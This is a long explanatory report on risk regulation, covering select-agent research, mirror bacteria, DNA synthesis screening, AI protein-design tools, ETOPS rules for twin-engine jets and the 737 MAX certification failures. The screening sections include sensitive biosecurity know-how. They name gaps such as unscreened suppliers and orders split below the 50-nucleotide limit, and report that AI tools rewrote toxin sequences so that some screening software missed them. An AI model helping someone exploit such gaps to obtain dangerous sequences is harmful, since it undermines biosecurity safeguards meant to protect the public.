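In CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism*, Casman described a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select-agent research. But papers on *Klebsiella*, the control, also became about 1.5 times as expensive, which the laws can't explain. Adjusting for that increase leaves anthrax papers about 3.7 times as expensive as before and Ebola papers about 1.5 times as expensive.

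Even these smaller figures probably overstate what the laws did. Morse notes that the study did not account for the type of research, the rising price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal work in high-containment laboratories. Funding for these two germs also rose after the 2001 attacks, and a field that gets a sudden increase in money may produce fewer papers per dollar for a while, whatever the rules. Morse has a stake in the argument, since he worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, but his objections are sound. Dias and her colleagues also acknowledged that their data were soft.

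The results on collaboration were mixed. International collaboration fell for anthrax but not for Ebola. More institutions took part after 2002, and military laboratories worked with others more often. Most of the scientists the team interviewed thought collaboration had increased, but they complained that paperwork and limits on sending samples had slowed it. In a separate survey in 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had spent research money on the security upgrades the rules required.

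The field grew after 2002, which is the most telling result for the direction of research. The abstract of *Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act*, by Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, reports an overall increase in papers, authors and newcomers. Washington made work on anthrax and Ebola more burdensome while funding much more of it, and the funding had the larger effect. Scientists had some reason to choose weaker strains, because the select-agent list leaves out certain less harmful ones, but counts of papers per dollar can't show how many did.

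### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be a cell with all of this reversed.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in Science and a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that immune systems recognize and break down germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so many defenses in people, animals and plants might fail against a mirror bacterium. Most of the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably fail too. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and asked funders not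 to support attempts. They doubted that built-in weaknesses, like those Curtiss gave χ1776, would make such a cell safe.

The scientists who issued the warning did not ask anyone to stop working on mirror molecules. A mirror protein can't reproduce, and because the body's enzymes break it down slowly, it might make a longer-lasting drug. Work that falls between mirror molecules and mirror cells is harder to judge. A mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins, could make such drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would also be a major component of a mirror cell. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists continued to discuss where research should stop.

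Some of the signers had been trying to build mirror cells. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up the work after looking into the risks. This is a more direct example of scientists changing course than anything in the gain-of-function story, and no regulator had told them to.

Official action followed in 2025, when UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The July 2026 American policy's funding ban covers the creation of mirror organisms, which it lists in a footnote on what counts as making an agent more harmful. But 虎嗅网 reports that no government had passed a law against such research by then, and that some scientists thought a ban premature.

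Stopping research on mirror bacteria was easier than stopping the influenza research, mainly because few people had anything to lose. There was no product to withdraw, only a handful of laboratories had the relevant skills, and the signers thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. The expected profits were in mirror molecules, which researchers could go on studying. In terms of Galasso and Luo's model, the dangerous option's payoff advantage was close to zero or negative, so weak pressure was enough to stop the work. The influenza researchers, by contrast, had grants, trained staff and a serious argument that their work would help prevent pandemics.

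That also makes the mirror case an easy test of restraint. Researchers have not yet had to hold back when a mirror cell was nearly within reach, or when a private funder wanted one. Work on mirror molecules will probably make the remaining steps cheaper. The scientific argument is also hard to settle, because nobody can observe how a mirror bacterium behaves without making one. Biologists relaxed the Asilomar-era rules partly because they could run cautious experiments with ordinary strains. They can test individual mirror molecules against immune systems, but testing a whole mirror bacterium would carry the risk they are trying to avoid.

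### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A ban on funding an experiment does little to stop someone who has the means to do it anyway, so governments have also turned to screening by companies that make DNA to order. Screening means checking each order against sequences from dangerous germs and toxins, and verifying the customer's identity.

The first American guidance on screening, issued in 2010, was voluntary. A 2024 framework was meant to make scientists with federal grants buy only from suppliers that screened, but the May 2025 executive order also required a replacement for it. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), this left the future of screening uncertain. The new policy came out 15 months late, on November 5, 2026.

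The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which campaigns for stronger screening laws, describes the new U.S. policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life-science money will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of the genetic code, with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also confirm each customer's identity, report flagged orders to federal authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The new policy takes full effect in October 2027.

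One part of the policy regulates the design of benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it. Manufacturers who want to sell to federally funded laboratories will have to build machines that won't run any job the screening software has not authorized, apart from limited offline use. But the requirement applies only to new machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of Science's coverage, quotes Gronvall's worry about the many synthesizers already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back, but doesn't require it. The NRC's aircraft-impact rule similarly exempted nuclear reactors already in service.

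The largest gap is that private companies, individuals and laboratories without federal funding can still buy from anyone. A supplier that also has federally funded customers may find it simpler to screen everybody, but one without them saves money by not screening. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, also worries that someone could divide an order into pieces below the 50-nucleotide limit. The older select-agent rules don't fill these gaps. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, they cover synthetic DNA only when it amounts to a complete genome, which leaves out most shorter sequences of concern.

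It is hard to say how much of the market screens today. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, which suggests that the current share is lower. Two bills before Congress would extend mandatory screening beyond federal grantees, and major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market. These companies have a commercial reason to support it, because they now compete with firms that avoid the expense of screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers.

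### AI tools for biological design

Biological design tools are AI models that propose new proteins or stretches of DNA. They could speed up work on drugs and vaccines, but they also weaken screening that looks for resemblance to known threats. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in Science that such tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that some screening software missed them. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work as toxins. The team made none of the toxins, so the study doesn't show how many would have been harmful.

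The July 2026 policy barely regulates the design stage. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even when a scientist uses software to design a new biological agent, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The policy applies once a research proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group of officials to monitor developments in the design tools.

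There is a reasonable argument for regulating at this point, since a design on a computer can't infect anyone and a rule against designing proteins would restrict much ordinary medical research. But this approach relies mostly on DNA screening, which doesn't yet cover all buyers and depends on NIST to keep up with the tools. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told Science that the agency has a lot to do in very little time and may not get the money.

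The rules lag behind both DNA synthesis and AI design tools, but they lag further behind the design tools. A standard for DNA suppliers is on the way, 16 years after the first voluntary guidance, while neither policy places a comparable requirement on the developers of design tools. NTI wants Congress to authorize NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences, and hopes for a law early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

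## Airliners: how twin-engine jets earned the right to cross oceans

Nobody can measure the danger of a mirror bacterium without making one. Aviation regulators have much better data, because engines stop in flight often enough to be counted and the airplane nearly always lands safely afterward. From the 1980s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used those counts to decide how far from an airport a twin-engine airliner could fly. To sell twin-engine airliners for ocean routes, a manufacturer had to show that the engines rarely failed.

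### The 60-minute rule

In 1936 an American airline had to show that it had usable airfields at least every 100 miles along a route. Under the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Scheduled Interstate Air Carrier Certification and Operation Rules* (1953), which took effect on October 1 of that year, an airliner with two or three engines could carry passengers only if it stayed within an hour of an adequate airport. The hour was measured at the airliner's normal cruising speed with one engine stopped. Most four-engine airliners could go more than 90 minutes from a landing area if they were light enough to keep climbing on two engines.

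The 1953 text covered scheduled flights within the continental United States. By 1985 the rule also applied to ocean routes and exempted three-engine jets. The pilots' union ALPA dates the rule to 1956 and says it reflected how unreliable piston engines were. According to AOPA's *Ocean Hops With ETOPS*, the rule left airline traffic across the oceans to aircraft with three or four engines. The Lockheed L-1011 and the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, wide-body airliners of the early 1970s, had three engines and so could fly routes closed to twins, though the rule was probably not the only reason for the third engine.

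The limit depended on the number of engines, regardless of how often they failed. Jet engines were far more reliable than piston engines, but a manufacturer could not get a twin onto longer routes just by improving its engines. The FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985) explains that officials had given little thought to changing the limit because most existing twins lacked the range for ocean flights. That reasoning is somewhat circular, since manufacturers had little reason to build a long-range twin that American airlines could not use fully.

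The 1953 rule let the government allow longer distances case by case. In 1977, the FAA used this power to let twins in the Caribbean fly up to 75 minutes from an airport. It later used the same power for a much larger program, ETOPS (extended operations).

### From 120 minutes to 180 and beyond

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) gives the history of the program and turns it into formal regulations.

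| Year | Maximum time from an airport | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 minutes | Very low estimated chance of losing both engines |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | At most 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
| 2000 | 207 minutes | North Pacific only, when nearer airports are unavailable |
| 2007 | Over 180 minutes in specified regions | At most 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |

The shutdown rate is the number of times an engine stops in flight, divided by the total hours the engines run. It is averaged over 12 months across all airplanes worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine, including those that never cross an ocean. A rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours means one shutdown every 50,000 engine-hours.

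The regulations contain the two thresholds usually cited, 0.05 for 120 minutes and 0.02 for 180, but 0.05 is only a starting point. Under the FAA's *Appendix K*, which covers design approval, a twin can qualify for 120 minutes at 0.05. If its rate is above 0.02, the manufacturer must also list corrections that would bring it down to 0.02. A separate regulation, which ARSA (2024) reproduces in a training question, requires the lower rate once airlines have made those corrections. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules, still showed the design thresholds in September 2026.

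Approval also depends on the airplane's other systems and on the airline. The airplane needs at least three independent electrical generators, so that losing an engine does not leave the pilots without instruments. Its cargo fire suppression system has to last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. Airlines have to track how much oil each engine burns, watch for signs of wear and make a special check before departure. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline normally needed a year's experience with an airplane before flying it 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 minutes before moving to 180.

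A low shutdown rate is limited evidence of an engine's reliability because shutdowns are rare. A new combination of airframe and engine normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service before approval, and a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours would produce an average of five in that time. An engine with a true rate of 0.03 would have five or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance. It therefore makes sense that the FAA also examines the cause of each shutdown and what the manufacturer has done about it.

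### Two failures on one flight

Suppose a twin flies for eight hours and is always three hours from the nearest airport. Each engine has a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, or 0.00002 per hour:

    first shutdown   = 2 engines × 8 hours × 0.00002 = 0.00032
    second shutdown  = 1 engine × 3 hours × 0.00002  = 0.00006
    both             = 0.00032 × 0.00006             ≈ 0.00000002

The chance that either engine shuts down during the flight is about 3.2 in 10,000. The chance that the other engine then stops before the airplane lands is about 6 in 100,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is about 2 in 100 million. At 1,000 such flights a day, both engines would shut down on a flight about once in 140 years.

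The next table repeats the calculation for other limits. The last row uses 330 minutes, which the FAA approved for some Boeing 777s in 2011.

| Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Time to airport | Both engines lost on an eight-hour flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 hours | 8 in 100 million |
| 0.02 | 3 hours | 1.9 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | 5.5 hours | 0.9 in 100 million |

The first row gives a risk of 1 in 100 million per hour of flight, exactly the limit the FAA set in 1985 for losing both engines to independent causes. The last row has the lowest risk despite the longest diversion because the shutdown rate is squared in the calculation, so halving it cuts the risk to a quarter. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) uses a similar model, which multiplies the length of the route by the average distance to an airport and the square of the shutdown rate.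 It concludes that at a shutdown rate of 0.01, independent engine failures no longer need to limit how far a twin can fly.

### When the same mistake stops both engines

These calculations hold only if the engine failures are independent. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel after a fuel-loading error and glided to a landing at Gimli, Manitoba. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 landed without power in the Azores after a fuel leak that its crew had not recognized. Two such landings in 18 years are hard to reconcile with a predicted rate of one in 140 years. In both cases the engines stopped because the plane ran out of fuel, not because two engines happened to break down on the same flight.

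More engines don't necessarily make a long flight safer. An Eastern Airlines L-1011 nearly lost all three engines after mechanics incorrectly installed the magnetic plugs that catch metal particles in the oil. Volcanic ash over Alaska severely damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747. The FAA uses these cases to argue that the biggest threats on long flights, whatever the number of engines, are failures with a shared cause, chains of failures and running out of fuel.

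Even a small share of such cases changes the result. Suppose that one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. On the eight-hour flight, the chance of losing both engines this way is 0.00032 × 0.001, or about 3.2 in 10 million. That is roughly 17 times the chance of two independent failures. Making the engines more reliable would therefore do little to reduce the risk unless it also removed the shared causes.

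ETOPS therefore restricts how airlines organize maintenance. They are supposed to plan routine work so that mechanics never do the same job on both engines during one visit. If they can't avoid it, they need procedures, such as an extra inspection or a ground test, to keep one mistake from affecting both. FedEx, KLM and the international airline association IATA argued that these limits were unnecessary because existing maintenance programs dealt with the problem. The FAA replied that those programs did not cover every important system. It had recorded ten cases since 1982 in which maintenance errors caused more than one engine to fail.

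The Code of Federal Regulations also requires an airline to look for common causes when its own shutdown rate exceeds 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours for routes up to 120 minutes, or 0.03 for routes up to 207 minutes. These limits are looser than some of the limits for the world fleet, partly because a single shutdown greatly raises a small airline's average. An airline with ten twins, each flying ten hours a day, runs its engines for 73,000 hours a year, so one shutdown gives it a rate of 0.014. The FAA does not withdraw an airline's approval for a high rate alone.

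The 2007 rule added design requirements to guard against known mistakes. A new ETOPS airplane must warn its crew of low fuel while it still has enough to reach an airport, and its oil tanks must not leak dangerously if a mechanic fits the cap badly. But the FAA exempted existing twin-engine designs from both requirements on routes that stay within 180 minutes of a diversion airport.

### The Boeing 777 and the decline of four-engine airliners

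Requiring years of service before ocean flights is awkward for manufacturers designing new airplanes for those routes. For the Boeing 777, the FAA created a method called early ETOPS, which replaced the service record with evidence from design and testing. Boeing had to show that it had removed the faults that caused shutdowns and diversions in earlier airplanes. It also had to test the airplane and its engines rigorously, and to report and fix significant problems before and after approval. The FAA approved the first 777s for 180 minutes in 1995, just before they began carrying passengers.

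This is the clearest case of ETOPS affecting a design, because the conditions applied while Boeing was still developing the airplane. Early ETOPS relies on the developer's analysis, as the new rules for reactors do, but ordinary service soon tests that analysis. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, a fleet of 100 twins flying ten hours a day would have about 15 shutdowns a year. An estimate of how often a new reactor's core will be damaged, by contrast, may go untested for decades.

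Twin-engine jets made fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Defense Daily reports that they came to dominate the North Atlantic and then took a growing share of Pacific flights from three- and four-engine jets. Airbus stopped producing the four-engine A340 in 2011 and delivered its last A380 in 2021. Boeing delivered the last 747 in early 2023.

With equally reliable engines, a four-engine airplane is safer than a twin in one respect, because it is less likely to lose too much thrust through independent failures. In the FAA's model, its engines would have to fail ten times as often as the twin's for the risks to be equal. But at modern shutdown rates that advantage is tiny, and twins had to meet requirements that jets with more engines did not. Boeing calculated that a modern four-engine jet on a 16-hour route could run out of fuel if it lost cabin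 pressure near the middle of the flight, because it would have to descend and burn more fuel. Airlines flying twins already had to carry enough fuel for this. The 2007 rule extended the requirement to passenger jets with three or four engines, over objections that 35 years of safe flying had shown such rules to be unnecessary.

### Would airlines have wanted reliable engines anyway?

Two engines usually cost less to fuel and maintain than four, which is probably the main reason airlines replaced their four-engine jets. ETOPS allowed the change but didn't create the demand for it. Airlines also had their own reasons to want reliable engines, since a shutdown can mean an expensive repair and stranded passengers.

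The timing gives this explanation some support. The FAA says that a new generation of very reliable twins entered service in the 1980s and that airlines then asked for longer routes, which means much of the improvement came before the program. Airlines with three- and four-engine jets also had shutdown rates far below what the FAA's risk model would have required of them. Many monitored engine wear voluntarily because it saved money.

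The FAA credits ETOPS with much of the later improvement, saying that manufacturers introduced better designs and aggressive maintenance to stay below the program's limits. Before ETOPS, the agency thought 0.02 was the best rate the industry could achieve, but rates then fell to 0.01 or lower. However, the FAA is judging its own program, and a limit of 0.02 doesn't explain why manufacturers went on to reach 0.01.

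The airlines' complaints are better evidence. Between 1985 and 1989 the FAA had no fixed engine shutdown rate for ETOPS and tried to have every known engine problem corrected. It kept adding required changes, even for airplanes it had already approved, until several airlines objected. In 1990 it agreed to stop adding them unless reliability fell short or a specific danger appeared. The airlines would have had little reason to object if they had been going to make all these changes for their own benefit.

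The good record of three- and four-engine jets is also a poor guide to what would have happened without ETOPS, because some of them shared engine families with twins. A manufacturer that fixed a fault to keep a twin's approval could use the same fix on a 747 engine. A fairer comparison would be with engines made only for short-haul airplanes, for which ETOPS approval mattered much less.

Self-interest and regulation are hard to separate here. A more reliable engine saved an airline some repairs and diversions, but under ETOPS it could also let the airline fly twins across an ocean. In Galasso and Luo's terms, the FAA made part of the profit from a new twin depend on its safety. Airlines would probably have got fairly reliable engines without this incentive. They had less reason of their own to pay for longer-lasting fire suppression or to keep mechanics from doing the same job on both engines,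 because the accidents these measures prevent are so rare that an airline might never have one.

### Deaths per passenger boarding

Flying has become much safer over the same period. According to MIT News' *Study*, the worldwide risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. That is about a 39-fold improvement, even though the latest period includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The figures do not cover 2025, when a collision over Washington and a crash in Ahmedabad, India, together killed more than 300 people.

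ETOPS can account for only a small part of this, because the figures cover every kind of fatal accident, and most happen near airports rather than in mid-ocean. Pilot training, weather forecasting, air traffic control and cockpit warnings all improved during the same decades. Only some of these improvements followed new rules, so we can't tell from the totals how much regulation contributed.

American figures have the same problem. In the late 1990s the FAA set out to cut the death rate on scheduled American passenger flights by 80% within about a decade. Barnett (2019) finds that the risk of death per boarding on US airlines fell by 98%, from 1 in 2.2 million in 1994–96 to 1 in 127.2 million in 2007–15. That doesn't prove the FAA's actions caused the drop, and the later figure rests largely on one crash, near Buffalo in 2009, so a second like it would have roughly doubled the rate.

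How a country runs and supervises its airlines seems to matter a good deal for safety, even when the airplanes are the same. In 2008–15, passengers' risk of death was 1 in 20 million boardings in the richest group of countries and 1 in 1 million in the least developed. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, so aircraft design can't explain most of the 20-fold gap. Wealth probably explains some of it, because it pays for better airports, better training and stricter inspection. But MIT News lists China with the United States, the European Union and Japan among the places with the safest airlines in 2008–17, although China was much poorer than the others.

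## Aircraft certification when it favours old designs

The FAA first approved the Boeing 737 in 1967. Fifty years later it approved the 737 MAX as a modified version of the same airplane, and two of the new jets crashed within five months of each other. ETOPS had given manufacturers a commercial reason to build more reliable engines, but the rules for modified airplanes gave Boeing a reason to keep its old cockpit alerts and to describe new flight-control software as a small addition to an existing system.

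### How an old design keeps its approval

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new kind of airliner needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. The manufacturer has to show through calculations, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets the safety standards in force at the time of application. Each airplane built then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design.

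A manufacturer that changes an existing design usually asks the FAA to amend the old certificate instead. The FAA then works through three questions:

1. Is the change so extensive that the FAA would have to examine almost the whole design again? If so, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.
2. Is the change "significant"? If it isn't, the manufacturer can go on using older standards. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, a change is automatically significant if it alters the airplane's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold.
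3. If the change is significant, which parts does it affect? Those parts must meet the latest standards, unless doing so would add little to safety or would be impractical.

The FAA adopted this approach partly to stop old designs from falling too far behind. Its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) explains that manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and repeatedly changing old ones. The exception for impractical changes is reasonable too, because a manufacturer might not make a small improvement if doing so meant redesigning the whole cockpit.

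### Why Boeing updated the 737

Boeing had been considering replacing the 737 since 2005, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, promising up to 15% better fuel efficiency from its new engines. The next month, the head of Boeing's airliner division still told employees that a new airplane was probably the right answer. That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing jets for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. In August 2011, Boeing announced the MAX instead of a new airplane.

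An industry analyst estimated that new engines for the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new airplane. Certification can explain only part of that gap, since a new airplane also needs years of engineering and new factory equipment. Boeing was also in a hurry, and updating the 737 was the quickest way to keep its customers.

Pilot training was another reason to keep the old design. Boeing wanted 737 pilots to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. In December 2011 it agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per airplane if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million.

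Boeing signed that contract four months after it announced the MAX, so the clause can't explain the decision to update the 737. The clause had more influence on smaller decisions later. A new warning system could be cheap to build but very expensive if it led the FAA to require simulator training.

### From larger engines to two crashes

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which can lead to a stall, where the wing loses lift. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

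MCAS relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the side of the airplane that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly when the angle was normal, even as the pilots pulled the nose back up.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns. In March 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer further, to meet FAA requirements for how the airplane behaved near a stall. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after the change. Within hours of approving the redesign, it asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

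On October 28, 2018, MCAS activated wrongly on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log. The next day, MCAS pushed the same airplane's nose down more than 20 times, and the airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

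Regulators around the world grounded the MAX. The FAA (2021) reviewed the plane before allowing it to fly again, and listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time the angle became too steep. The FAA required simulator training after all.

### Certification rules

The old approval affected the cockpit alerts. Since 1982, new airliners have generally had a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first, but the MAX did not have one. The FAA had decided in 2012 that the MAX was a significant change, so the latest alerting standard applied unless Boeing obtained an exception. In an internal presentation that June, Boeing staff proposed arguing that the standard was impractical and asked the finance department for help with "how to structure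 our cost story". The FAA granted the exception.

Both crews faced several alarms at once. Some experts think a modern system would have reduced their confusion, but nobody can be sure it would have saved either flight.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose team included specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for changed airplanes. It also found that this process worked for individual changes but did not adequately cover how they combined, interacted with older systems or affected the crew. Boeing's application listed 201 significant differences from the previous 737.

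A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked experts whether the 737 MAX would have been safer if Boeing had applied for a new type certificate, and reported that they consistently said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have required modern alerts.

A new type certificate for the 737 MAX would have meant a better alerting system, but the process would not necessarily have exposed the danger of relying on a single sensor. Boeing would still have written the safety assessment, and could have made the same assumption that pilots would respond quickly to a fault. Boeing's 787 was a completely new design with a new type certificate, and the FAA still missed a serious fire hazard in the batteries.

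### Delegated checks

The FAA authorizes some of an airliner manufacturer's employees to check parts of the aircraft for compliance on the agency's behalf. These employees know the design well, but their careers depend on the company they are checking. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

The House committee describes several warnings that did not reach the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four authorized employees knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another authorized employee asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. The rules allowed some of these warnings to go unreported,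 which is a flaw in the rules.

The committee blamed excessive delegation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review took no position on whether delegation was a good idea, but asked whether the process had become so bureaucratic that it discouraged useful communication.

### Boeing's own choices

No rule required Boeing to use one sensor, and its MCAS for an Air Force tanker used two. In 2013, again without a rule requiring it, managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a computer-based check on the airspeed readings, a safety feature the 787 already had. They did so because of the cost and because it might lead to simulator training.

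The same concern affected how Boeing described MCAS. In the minutes of a 2013 meeting, employees warned that emphasizing it as "a new function" might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it as an addition to the existing speed trim system.

The approved MAX design included an alert that told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing learned in 2017 that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the airplanes, but it kept delivering them and planned to fix the alert in 2020. A stricter standard for changed airplanes would not have prevented this failure, because the airplanes did not match the design that had been approved.

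### The 2020 law and the fight over cockpit alerts

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf, and called for better evidence about how pilots respond to faults. It also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying any airliner without a modern crew-alerting system.

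Boeing did not finish certifying the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10 before the December 2022 deadline. It asked Congress for more time, and its chief executive said it might cancel the MAX 10 if Congress refused. Boeing argued that pilots who moved between MAX models with different alerts could make mistakes. Relatives of the crash victims opposed the extension because Congress had written the alerting requirement in response to those crashes.

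The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes the compromise Congress reached. The alerting requirement now covers only designs whose manufacturers applied for certification on or after December 27, 2020, which leaves out both MAX models. In return, every MAX must have a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which uses other flight data to help detect a bad sensor reading, and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings.

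The FAA certified the MAX 10 on October 20, 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*), which set the deadlines for the rest of the fleet. New MAX airplanes need the improvements from October 2027, and those already flying need them by October 2029. Unlike the NRC's aircraft-impact rule, the compromise therefore makes owners of existing airplanes pay for improvements. But pilots of every MAX will still fly without the full alerting system that Congress originally demanded.

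The FAA has also changed how it reviews Boeing's designs. For the MAX 7, which it certified in August, the agency carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' likely responses (FAA, 2026). It required Boeing to change the flight-control software and alerts and to redesign an engine anti-icing system that could overheat. Approval came nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled the airplane, though the pandemic and Boeing's own technical problems added to the delay (ABC News, *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight*, 2026).

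The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. In July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all new MAX and 787 airplanes, after eight months of data showing consistent production quality (FAA, 2026). This authority covers final checks on individual airplanes, not approval of their designs.

Work on the rule for changed airplanes has moved more slowly. The 2020 law required the FAA to reconsider the rule, but the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) was still making recommendations in July 2026. One recommendation is that the FAA work out how the public could comment on exceptions for impractical changes, such as the one Boeing got for its alerts. Others would define "impractical" more clearly and set out a method for finding every part of an airplane that a change affects.

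At least one recommendation might favor old designs. When the FAA decides whether a change is significant, it currently considers how much its standards have changed since the original approval. The committee wants it to stop. This would make decisions more predictable but remove one reason to examine a very old design more closely.

### Safety equipment in small aircraft

Owners of small private aircraft have faced a similar problem with far less money at stake. Many fly single-engine airplanes from the 1960s and 1970s. They can legally keep the original instruments but often need a separate approval to install new ones. An instrument maker that sells only a few hundred units for each airplane model has few customers to share the cost of those approvals.

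Angle-of-attack indicators are the best-known example. An airplane stalls when its wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The stall speed depends on the airplane's weight and how tightly it is turning, so an airspeed gauge is an imperfect warning. An angle-of-attack indicator shows the pilot directly how close the wing is to stalling. Military jets had used these indicators for decades, and people who built their own airplanes could install inexpensive ones without the usual approval, but the owner of a factory-built Cessna could not install one as easily.

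The FAA has tried several remedies.

| Year | Change | Aircraft that benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Makers of angle-of-attack indicators can certify by letter that they meet an industry standard | Existing |
| 2016 | Simpler approval for other optional safety equipment | Existing |
| 2017 | Broad safety objectives replace many detailed design requirements | Mainly new designs |
| 2025 | A limit on stalling speed replaces the light-sport category's weight limit | Mainly new designs |

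The 2014 and 2016 policies tie the amount of review to how dangerous a failure would be. If an optional indicator fails, the pilot still has all the instruments the airplane was approved with. MCAS used the same kind of measurement, but it could move the stabilizer, so a false reading was far more dangerous.

Under the 2017 rewrite, a manufacturer can propose its own way of meeting a safety objective. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee wants the FAA's guidance on changed aircraft to account for this approach. The light-sport category goes further by letting manufacturers declare that their aircraft meet industry standards instead of obtaining a type certificate. But its old weight limit, 1,320 pounds for most airplanes, discouraged designers from adding a stronger structure or extra safety equipment.

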